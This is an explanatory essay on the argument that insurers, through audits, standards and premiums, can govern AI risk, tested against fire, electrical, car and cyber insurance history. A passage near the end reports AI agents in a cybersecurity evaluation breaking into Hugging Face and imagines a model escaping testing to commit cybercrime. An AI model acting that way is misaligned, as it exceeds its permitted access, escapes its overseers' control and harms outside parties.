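# Insurance as AI governance: the "Underwriting Superintelligence" argument

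## What does the essay argue, and how is its mechanism meant to work?

"Underwriting Superintelligence" is an essay about how to make artificial intelligence safer without slowing it down. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang published it on 15 July 2025. They propose that insurance companies do much of the work usually expected of a regulator. Because insurers would pay when AI systems cause harm, they would have reason to find out which systems are dangerous, charge more to cover them and refuse to cover the worst. To underwrite something is to take on its risk for a price, and "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task.

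The three men founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that sells the standards, audits and insurance the essay recommends for AI systems, so they stand to gain if the essay persuades readers. Kvist had been the first product hire at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Dattani had been a partner at McKinsey and chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC launched publicly eight days after the essay appeared, with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

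### Some insurance terms

Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer its customers, and each year there is a 2% chance of a mistake costing $1 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000 a year. An insurer that takes over this risk will charge a premium that covers the expected loss plus its costs, its profit and a margin for uncertainty, perhaps $30,000 in all. If a safeguard halves the chance of the mistake, the expected loss falls by $10,000. If the premium falls by as much, the company saves money by adopting any such safeguard that costs less than $10,000 a year, even if no official orders it to.

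For this to work, the company must be liable for the mistake, meaning it has a legal duty to pay for the harm done to others. Otherwise it has little reason to insure against that harm. The insurer must also be able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Insurers judge this through underwriting, in which they also decide whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions.

An insurer that misjudges risk can lose its best customers. If half its customers are firms with an expected loss of $10,000 and half are firms with an expected loss of $50,000, and it charges them all something near the average, the careful firms will find the cover poor value and leave. The remaining firms will cost the insurer $50,000 each on average. Economists call this tendency for the riskiest customers to be the most eager buyers adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a customer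 takes less care because someone else now bears the loss. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they can also require safety standards as a condition of cover, adjust premiums to risk, monitor customers, and refuse some claims. Insurers also pass on part of the risk they have accepted by buying insurance of their own, known as reinsurance.

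### From premises to conclusion

Kvist, Dattani and Wang describe AI policy as a walk along a tightrope. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The West must keep advancing quickly in AI, because if it slows down alone, China could dominate the century.
2. A serious accident would halt progress, as accidents halted nuclear power.
3. Voluntary safety commitments fail, because competition rewards the companies that drop them.
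4. Legislation moves too slowly to keep up with the technology.
5. So a party that loses money when AI fails should set the rules and enforce them.

The claim about China drew some of the sharpest replies when readers discussed the essay on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. Hadfield and Clark (2023) make a better-documented objection in *Regulatory Markets*. They point out that China has regulated its own AI companies since 2021, starting with recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media and, in August 2023, generative AI. They think this record contradicts the common picture of a rival that will not regulate. The record weakens the idea that any binding rule hands China the lead. It is weaker evidence against the founders' premise as worded, which concerns a slowdown by one side only, because a country with rules can still overtake one that has stopped.

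Kvist has since repeated the nuclear comparison in the Cosmos Institute's interview series *What Will You Build For*. He said that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl killed the promise of nuclear power for a generation, and that courts and voters would shut down AI in the same way. He also called the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that combines private nuclear insurance with government support, a blueprint for enabling risky and valuable technology. But Congress passed that law in 1957, so American nuclear power already had its insurance scheme when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and the industry stalled anyway. Insurance might make an accident less likely, but the nuclear case gives no reason to think that it protects an industry from the public's reaction to one.

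Kvist told Goldman that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary commitments. A safeguard takes time and money, so a rival that skips it can release its product first. Charging the rival a higher premium would remove some of that advantage, provided the rival needs insurance.

The premise that legislation is slow is the easiest to support, at least in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules while Congress was still drafting bills. But experts in the same report said American law may not cover AI agents that act against their operators' wishes. That would be a problem for insurers, who have no loss to price if nobody owes the victims anything.

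Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. The founders reach it largely by ruling out promises and statutes, which does not show that insurers would do better. That depends on whether an insurer can measure the risk well enough to reward the right behaviour, which is what the founders' "incentive flywheel" is meant to achieve.

### The flywheel, step by step

Dattani gave the fullest account of the mechanism in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. In his account, an insurer that covers an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) has to pay when the agent leaks customer records or misstates a company's policy. The insurer therefore wants evidence about how the agent behaves before it accepts that risk.

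The evidence comes from audits, in which an independent auditor checks the company's safeguards and then attacks the system (red teaming) to see how often it fails. Insurers normally price a risk from records of past claims, but AI changes so fast that those records describe systems nobody uses any more. Companies also absorb many small losses without telling an insurer. Dattani argues that test results can fill this gap as synthetic data in the insurer's pricing model.

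This is the hardest step because the premium depends not only on the failure rate, which the audit measures, but also on how often people will attack and how much damage they will do, which laboratory tests can't measure. Suppose an agent leaks confidential data in 3 of every 1,000 hostile attempts, and each leak costs $1 million. If attackers make ten attempts a year, the expected loss is $30,000. If they make a thousand, it is $3 million. One reader on frontpage objected that the essay skips this difficulty by assuming insurers would "accurately assess risk through technical testing". The founders have since conceded much of this. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that sophisticated risk modelling for the most advanced systems is still missing, and that without it insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour.

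An audit needs a standard to check against. If every auditor tested for different failures, an underwriter could not compare two agents or explain why one should cost more to insure. A written standard gives every auditor the same list of requirements. It can also help define due care, the level of precaution that the law requires of a responsible company, so that a court need not rely on hindsight.

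A company that meets the standard can show its certificate to customers. Large businesses hesitate to buy AI products they cannot assess, and the founders expect them to favour vendors that an auditor has checked and an insurer has agreed to cover. More sales bring more demand for insurance, and the premiums pay for better tests and standards. AIUC has built its own business this way, and the price and availability of its cover depend on audit results, as Insurance Journal reported at the launch.

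Dattani argues that the insurer's own interest keeps the requirements sensible, because nobody buys the insurance if they are too strict and the insurer pays for the accidents if they are too loose. Credit rating agencies lacked this balance before the 2008 financial crisis, since the issuers of securities paid them for ratings and investors took the losses when the ratings proved wrong. Kvist himself names the agency Moody's as an example of how private governance can fail, but he and Dattani rely on insurers, unlike rating agencies, having to pay when they are too lenient.

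One of the essay's examples shows that a business can be liable for the errors of an AI system it deploys, and so might want to pass that risk to an insurer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and made it pay, though only about 800 Canadian dollars.

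The other example is Microsoft's promise in 2023 to protect business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools. Trout and colleagues recount that vendors soon had to make such promises to compete, and that smaller vendors, who could not credibly make them alone, bought insurance and had to adopt the safeguards insurers required. This illustrates the flywheel well, but Microsoft itself needed no insurer because it is rich enough to keep its promise without one. The pressure to buy insurance falls most heavily on small vendors, while the companies that build the most powerful models are much closer to Microsoft's position.

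### Three layers, from millions to billions

The founders want to build the flywheel at three levels of the AI industry: agents, the products that businesses put to work; foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that a few companies train and many others build on; and data centres, which house the computers that everything runs on. The essay proposes backing the effort with more than $100 billion over five years, starting with risks of around a million dollars and working up to risks of billions.

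That order makes sense because small losses happen often enough for an insurer to learn from them, and it can survive its early mistakes. In the podcast, Dattani cited a study by the accounting firm EY that found large enterprises lost about a million dollars to AI failures, and smaller companies lost thousands or tens of thousands. But lessons from small losses may not apply to larger risks. An insurer could learn a great deal from customer-service agents that misquote refund rules and still know very little about whether a foundation model would help someone make a biological weapon. Agents built on the same model also share its faults, so losses that looked independent could occur together.

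The founders' market forecasts also need some caution. Goldman reported that Kvist expected insurance for AI agents to become a $500 billion market by 2030. But the essay, in a passage that a reader quoted on frontpage, gives the same figure as the forecast for all business spending on AI by that year. Premiums are very unlikely to equal all the spending they protect.

### What the founders ask of others

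The essay sets out 25 actions, several of which show how much the plan depends on people outside AIUC. Insurers would make clear whether their policies cover harm from AI. Most policies currently don't mention it, and Kvist says insurers therefore haven't charged for it. He and Dattani compare this with the early 2000s, when insurers and customers spent years in court over whether old policies covered computer failures, until cyber insurance became a separate product. Auditors would run technical tests on AI systems instead of taking a company's word, and would produce results that underwriters can use.

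The founders ask for more from government, including clearer rules on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, mandates (laws that oblige companies to take part), and backstops, in which the state promises to pay losses above what private insurance can carry. The person who posted the essay on Hacker News, writing as "we", suggested that private markets should bear at least the first $10 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends preparing a federal backstop and licensing independent verifiers. CSIS is a Washington think tank that does not sell AI insurance, so the idea has support beyond those who would profit from it.

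The essay leaves the technical rules to insurers and auditors but relies on the state, not just the market, to create much of the demand for them. Its claim to be faster than regulation is therefore strongest for ordinary business risks, where customers already ask for cover. If a wealthy developer would rather go without cover, the flywheel may have to wait for legislation, the slow process the founders hoped to outpace.

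Liability is where this dependence matters most. Several readers on the forum objected that the scheme fails if society bears the harm and the company does not, and one thought it would work only with large class actions. The poster replied that insurers could help to clarify liability. Their role is limited, because a policy's wording settles only what the insurer owes its customer. Courts and legislatures decide what the customer owes a victim. The founders now seem to put less trust in the courts as well. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) says that liability under existing common law "will not suffice", because courts are slow and poorly equipped and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations. It proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, for the leading AI companies. The insurer would enforce standards,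 review incidents and pool safety research.

### Earlier proposals for private regulators

The idea that private bodies might regulate AI is older than AIUC. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom Kvist has named as an underrated thinker, set out a version with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their model, governments decide what regulation must achieve, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents. They license private regulators, which devise ways to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but all must meet the level of safety the government sets.

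Hadfield and Clark assign that last decision to government because they see two deficits in existing policy. The first is technical, since legislators struggle to turn broad aims into precise requirements for AI systems. The second is democratic. Engineers could safely settle standards for screw threads or boiler safety because nobody disagreed about the purpose. AI standards also involve contested choices, such as what counts as unfair discrimination, and private bodies do not answer to voters for those choices. This objection applies with some force to insurers, which have no financial reason to prevent a harm for which nobody can sue.

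The policy analyst Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would license private bodies to certify AI developers and audit them every year. A certified developer would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection.

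Ball shares the founders' worry about China but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about liability. He fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He also argues that judges and juries lack the expertise to write AI standards, that lawyers pursue whichever company has the most money, and that only about half of what courts award in such cases reaches the victims. More liability does not always produce more insurance, either. By his account, after American courts expanded liability in the mid-twentieth century, uncertainty grew so great that by the 1980s vaccine makers, day-care providers and even municipalities could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Kvist and his co-founders need liability that is both substantial and predictable, and a liability shield as broad as Ball's would remove many of the claims that their insurers are supposed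 to price.

In 2026 Connecticut took an intermediate approach, passing a law that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such laws developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, which rewards leniency, and proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy. A careless certifier in Connecticut or under Ball's plan, or a careless private regulator under Hadfield and Clark's, risks losing its licence, but an insurer would also have to pay claims.

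## Does the history of insurance support the claim?

"Underwriting Superintelligence" argues that insurers have made new technologies safer before, and gives three examples from American history: Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer, Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. How well each example supports the claim depends on what the insurers did, whether someone else had already done it, and whether fewer people or buildings were harmed as a result.

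### Fire in Philadelphia

Pennsylvania regulated fire risks before Franklin responded to Philadelphia's fire crisis. It adopted *An act for preventing accidents that may happen by fire* in 1700 and *An act for regulating party-walls, buildings and partition-fences* in 1720, according to the catalogue of Britain's National Archives. Trout and colleagues, however, write that Franklin solved the crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives".

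Franklin's volunteer fire brigade, the Union Fire Company, came next, in 1736. Its rules, which survive in Hall of Flame's *Articles of the Union Fire Company*, required members to hurry to any fire near a member's house with their buckets and bags, and set a fine of five shillings for each one missing. The insurer, the Philadelphia Contributionship, opened 16 years later, in 1752. The colonies had an earlier insurer, in Charleston, which collapsed after a great fire in 1740, when it was five years old, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*.

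Franklin credited the brigades. More than fifty years after founding the first one, he wrote in his *Autobiography* that the city had never since lost more than one or two houses at a time. He was praising his own creation, and the insurer had been operating for most of that period, so we can't tell from his remark how much each contributed. But the remark doesn't support the idea that insurance solved the problem.

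The Contributionship did make demands of its customers. Its directors required a surveyor's written report on each house before insuring it, according to an essay in The Philadelphia Contributionship's archive. They charged more for houses containing riskier businesses, such as chemists and malthouses. They also required a trap door to the roof so that people could reach a chimney fire, according to the online history *The Philadelphia Contributionship*. They refused to insure Mrs Lydia Biddle's home because an unlawful wooden bakehouse adjoined it, so in her case the insurer was helping to enforce a public rule.

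From 1769 The Philadelphia Contributionship refused to insure wooden buildings, which encouraged people to build in brick. Its *Timeline* records that in 1795 it joined other insurers in asking the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts. Refusing cover did not fully protect the company, because an uninsured wooden house could still set fire to an insured brick house next door.

The company also stopped insuring houses with shade trees, which could feed a fire and get in the way of the hoses. The encyclopedia dates this to 1781, while the company's timeline records a vote by policyholders in 1784. Homeowners who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival insurer, known as the Green Tree, and the Contributionship dropped its ban in 1810. This fits Dattani's argument that customers will abandon an insurer whose requirements are too strict. But customers may also abandon one whose requirements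 are sensible but inconvenient, and it can take years of claims to tell whether a requirement is sensible or too strict.

It is hard to say how many fires these rules prevented. Philadelphia still had large fires, including one that destroyed 52 buildings in 1839 and another that destroyed 354 in 1850. Elsewhere, insurers often misjudged the danger badly. The historian Baranoff describes in *Shaped by Risk* how catastrophic fires bankrupted waves of American insurers in the industry's early years.

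### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity is a better example for the founders. William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, proposed testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but his employers turned him down. Then the 1893 Chicago World's Fair ran miles of new wiring through buildings faced with plaster and jute. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair, but they brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring and insured it at least partly because of what he found. A year later, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, he opened a testing laboratory with backing from fire insurers and some manufacturers.

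The laboratory started with $350 of equipment and wrote its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* (updated 2018). Manufacturers submitted samples, and the engineers tried to make them fail. About half of the products passed. Inspectors then visited the factories to check that the goods being made matched the samples. By 1923 the laboratory was issuing fifty million labels a month. In the early 1920s, before the federal government took over air safety, it also certified aircraft, whose owners needed its certificate to get insurance. In this case, insurers paid for standards and testing before the state did.

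But the insurers' direct funding ended in 1916 or 1917, and manufacturers' fees have supported the laboratory since. So for most of its history, the founders' best example has been paid by the companies it checks, the arrangement that failed badly at the credit rating agencies. Manufacturers had to pay whether their products passed or failed, which reduced the laboratory's temptation to be lenient. Insurers also relied on the label to judge risk, so a worthless one would have cost them money.

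The label alone couldn't keep dangerous products off the market. Wernick notes that the electric iron appeared in 1912, became very popular and frequently started fires, but the laboratory did not list one as safe until 1926.

Fire insurers' priorities could also lead them to overlook other dangers. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work and that of other fire-prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos doesn't burn, and it saved many lives, according to the authorised history. But its dust killed people who mined, made or removed it, and the resulting claims reached insurers only decades later.

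The authorised history says that the laboratory has prevented "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths, which is plausible but not a measurement. American fire losses were still very high. One estimate from 1910, which the Richmond Fed cites, put them at $500 a minute, or about $260 million a year. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf blamed insurance, arguing that people found it simpler to buy a policy than to build a fireproof house. This is the moral hazard argument, but it can't be the whole explanation, because European cities also had fire insurance and Metcalf thought they were much safer.

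### Cars and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action, according to the AIUC founders. That is about right if federal action means the first federal standards for new cars, which took effect in 1968, though Congress passed the main car-safety law in 1966. But in those years, the institute mostly supported other organisations' road-safety programmes. It became a serious research body only after William Haddon, who had just finished running the new federal safety agency, took charge in 1969.

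The crash ratings that made the institute famous began in 1995, about 16 years after the federal government started its own crash-test programme for consumers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) repeats a claim that car insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal agency did. The claim has some support, since the insurer Liberty Mutual helped Cornell's engineers build a prototype safety car in the 1950s, but carmakers were free to ignore it.

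The essay says deaths per mile fell by 80%, and Trout and colleagues say they fell by 90% over the 20th century. Both figures are reasonable for different periods. The United States had about 18 road deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles in 1925, a little over 5 in 1959 and about 1.7 in 1995. The rate had fallen by about 70% before the institute existed, and by about 90% before it published its first crash ratings. Safer roads, seat belts, better emergency care and laws against drunk driving all helped, so insurers don't deserve credit for the whole decline.

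Insurers have a stronger claim to some credit for the airbag. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified it. Airbags later became compulsory. Insurers had strong financial reasons to want airbags, but they got them by fighting for regulation. AIUC's founders hope to move faster than regulation.

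There is more direct evidence for insurers' recent practice of offering discounts to drivers who let a device monitor their driving. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman which found that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and that they became 30% safer after doing so. The founders need this sort of result because it separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of careful people to volunteer for it.

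### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data theft is a closer parallel to AI, and a much less encouraging one. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts that many people in government and industry then believed insurers would improve security better than regulators could, because insurers could learn from claims data which protections worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers also updated their policies every year, while government could take many years to pass one regulation. The AIUC founders make almost the same case for AI.

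The cyber insurance market grew, but Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that it did little to make computer systems safer. The problem began with a lack of data. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal information, and other states followed. Companies had no general duty to report other attacks, and most didn't report them for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Early cyber policies therefore covered little except data breaches, the only kind of incident for which disclosure laws had produced some data.

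Even good records would have gone out of date quickly, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. The insurers hadn't expected the surge, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up with the claims, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

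Insurers also had trouble telling a secure company from an insecure one. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of testing the customer's systems. For example, a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did this poorly. Brokers and customers disliked more thorough checks, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to a competitor that didn't.

Most insurers couldn't measure security well, so they based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose two retailers each have $50 million in revenue and pay the same premium, but one spends an extra $200,000 on security. That retailer doesn't get the discount that was supposed to encourage such spending.

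Insurers could still have insisted on particular safeguards, but they had little evidence about which ones worked best, partly because of their own lawyers. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and that lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, in case the victims' lawyers get hold of the report. The incentive is to limit legal costs, which a 2015 Ponemon Institute study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff put at an average of $1.07 million per breach, more than the cost of detecting and investigating it. But an insurer that keeps the findings out of the record also loses the information it needs to prevent the next breach.

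Defenders of cyber insurance usually point to multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard across the industry. Trout adds that an insurer doesn't need to price a safeguard precisely if it can refuse to cover companies that lack it. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require multi-factor authentication, but point out that a company may turn it on for most accounts and forget a few old ones, and a questionnaire won't reveal the gap.

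Insurers probably sped up the safeguard's adoption, but they weren't alone. New York's financial regulator, for instance, required many of the firms it supervises to use the safeguard from 2018, before the ransomware surge made insurers much stricter. The safeguard's spread also doesn't show that insurers reduced hacking. To show that, we would need to compare similar companies with and without insurers' requirements.

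Trout, who works for AIUC, defends the industry by citing its loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since fallen. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, which pushed people into working from home on poorly protected systems. That may explain much of the rise, though Schwarcz and Wolff date the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic reached the United States.

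A healthy loss ratio shows that insurers are making money, not that their customers are safer. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $50 million has a loss ratio of 50%. If attacks double its claims to $100 million and it doubles its premiums to $200 million, the ratio is still 50%, even though its customers have suffered twice the damage. Trout acknowledges that his figures provide little evidence about whether insurers can price an individual company's risk.

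Schwarcz and Wolff's case also has a gap. They explain convincingly why insurers had weak tools, but they don't show how many attacks there would have been without insurers. They prefer regulation that makes companies report incidents and test their systems, though they admit it would face some of the same difficulties. But a government can at least make companies hand over data, as Congress did for operators of critical infrastructure in 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

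AIUC proposes to address the questionnaire problem by testing AI systems directly. This would be an improvement, but cyber insurers could also have done more testing, and they found that customers preferred an easier application. AIUC will have to show that customers will put up with its audits when a competitor offers coverage without them.

### The wider debate

Legal scholars have debated this for more than a decade. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers with regulators, since both have to estimate how likely a harm is and decide which precautions are worth taking. Trout summarises several reasons why insurers might reduce risks, even though those risks create their business. Once an insurer has sold a policy, preventing accidents saves it money. It can also charge safer customers lower premiums, which helps it win business, and large companies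 often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz answered with *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One of their main objections is that an insurer that invests in prevention may not keep the benefit. Suppose it spends $50,000 teaching a factory to prevent fires. At renewal, a competitor that spent nothing can offer the much safer factory a lower price. Insurers that expect this will spend less on prevention. Critics have also documented insurers that charged too little to gain market share, or that helped customers avoid liability by box-checking and hiding information.

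The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to Trout, nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing it. They disagree about how often this happens and under what conditions.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Abraham and Schwarcz's objection helps to explain why insurers did their best work when they worked together. Fire insurers funded Merrill's laboratory through their trade associations, as car insurers did the highway institute, so no single company had to pay for research that its competitors could use for free. Cyber insurers mostly competed with each other instead. Trout also finds that the best-known successes nearly all involve mutuals like the Contributionship, in which customers who take precautions share the savings. On this point, the historical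 evidence supports the mutual that AIUC's founders have proposed.

How easily people can detect a loss and find its cause matters just as much. People notice when a house burns down or a car crashes, and can usually find out why. Some AI risks are like this. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find it fairly easy to collect data on self-driving car crashes and price the risk. But if a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved. And a company whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account has good reason to keep the mistake quiet, as hacked companies did with breaches.

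A light switch that passed Merrill's tests would behave much the same a year later, so an annual check was often enough. An AI agent can change whenever its developer updates the model, and attackers will look for new ways to fool it. In this respect, most AI systems look more like computer networks than light switches. But AI can also fail by accident, and those failures may be easier to predict.

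In the older cases, the government was also involved. Philadelphia had building laws before it had an insurer, and airbags became universal because a federal rule required them. Insurers added inspections, research and pressure for stricter rules, all of which would be useful for AI. But an insurer that excludes AI from its policies pays no claims when AI fails, so it has little reason to make AI safer. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites.

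## When would insurance make AI companies more careful?

Insurers sometimes reduce harm despite moral hazard, and Trout tries to work out when. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported his research. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) notes that his employer, AIUC, did not fund the research and that he finished it before he joined the company.

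### Trout's model

The model starts with an imaginary firm that has no insurance, knows all its risks and must pay for all the harm it causes. This firm keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Real firms often stop sooner because of problems that Trout calls distortions. A founder may be overconfident about an untested product. A company may not fund safety research that its rivals could copy, and a manager who expects to change jobs in three years has little reason to prevent an accident that might happen once in thirty years.

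Insurance then pushes the firm in two directions. Moral hazard makes it less careful, especially if the policy covers most of the loss. Insurers make it more careful when they inspect its work, set conditions, charge more for dangerous behaviour or pay for research. The difference is what Trout calls the net regulatory effect:

net regulatory effect = insurers' prevention efforts − moral hazard

If the result is negative, insurance has increased harm. An insurer can help only if some distortion has led the firm to take too little care and the insurer can correct it.

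Trout does not estimate the size of either term, and he relies mainly on economic theory. So his model can help identify where insurance might work, but we can't use it to estimate how much safer insurance would make any particular company.

Trout expects insurance to have less effect when the victims are the firm's own customers. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy from someone else, so the firm loses money even if nobody sues. Strangers who get hurt have no such influence, so liability may be the firm's only financial reason to protect them. He also expects insurance to have more effect on rare disasters than on small, frequent accidents. He cites studies of pollution insurance in which cover for small, frequent pollution had a weak effect at best and sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills seemed to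 reduce harm.

This is awkward for AIUC, because a customer-service agent that gives bad advice mostly causes small losses to the customers of the business using it. But businesses buying agents often can't tell which ones are reliable. Trout thinks insurers can help, since they have good reason to certify products honestly if they have to pay for failures.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, an AI agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 million loss. Suppose the safeguard that halves the expected loss to $10,000 costs $8,000 a year. Whether the company buys it depends on who pays for the loss. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

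| The company's position | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable, no insurance | $20,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Insured at a flat premium | $20,000 | $28,000 | No |
| Insured at a premium that tracks its risk | $20,000 | $18,000 | Yes |

The flat premium creates moral hazard. A premium that tracks risk removes it, but this only restores the company's original incentive, since the company would have bought the safeguard without any insurance. Trout similarly argues that companies racing for market share would face the same trade-off as before if insurers did nothing except charge accurate premiums.

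Any improvement therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the insurer's better information. Suppose the company wrongly believes that the chance of a loss is 0.5%. It will expect the safeguard to save only $2,500 and won't buy it. An insurer that has seen similar agents fail could charge $20,000 without the safeguard and $10,000 with it, which would change the company's mind. But a company that expects to lose only $5,000 a year probably won't pay $10,000 for insurance. Companies that could learn the most from an insurer are therefore the least likely to buy insurance, unless a client or the law requires it. This is one reason Trout favours compulsory cover for the largest risks.

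An insurer can also pay for work that no single company would fund. If a new test costs $50,000 to develop and would save each of ten companies $10,000, none of them would develop it alone. An insurer that covers all ten could spend the $50,000 and prevent $100,000 in claims.

Checking customers costs money too. In the example, the safeguard has a net benefit of only $2,000 a year, so a $3,000 audit would cost more than it gained. Trout finds that insurers put more effort into large commercial policies than small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. AIUC's policies covered losses of up to $50 million at its launch, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. A shared standard could make checks cheaper for policies of that size, because the auditor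 would not have to design new tests for each customer.

Trout argues that even crude premiums can do some good if they rise with the amount of AI a company uses. A charge of $20,000 per agent would discourage a company from deploying agents that earned less than that, but it would not make the remaining agents safer.

### Liability has to bite

The example assumes that the company must pay for the whole loss. If victims usually can't sue, or can't prove who was at fault, the company might expect to pay $2,000 a year instead of $20,000. Neither the company nor its insurer would then have a financial reason to spend $8,000 on the safeguard.

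AI companies already face large claims for some kinds of harm. CSIS notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds, and that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But someone harmed by an AI agent that acted against its operator's wishes may have a much harder case than a copyright owner, who can point to a specific work and a law that protects it.

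California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) only partly addresses this. It protects whistleblowers and requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government, but it does not settle who must compensate victims. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have clarified developers' liability for certain catastrophic harms. Trout still considers SB 53 a step in the right direction because its reporting rules make it harder for liability insurers to save money by helping customers hide evidence of negligence.

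He would prefer a rule under which victims of certain AI catastrophes did not have to prove negligence, and he cites workers' compensation as a precedent. After American employers became clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factory technology also improved in those years, so the decline was not all due to insurers. Workers' compensation also left insurers with less to gain from arguing about fault.

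One accident Trout imagined in 2025 was an AI model escaping during testing and committing cybercrimes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, insurers will have a strong reason to ask how a developer contains its agents during tests. Insurers would learn much less about what developers owe if the case settled without a ruling.

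### Audits have to measure the real risk

Even if the company is liable, its insurer has to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. CSIS considers this the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Trout is more optimistic because auditors can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to see how it fails, which they could not do with a nuclear power plant.

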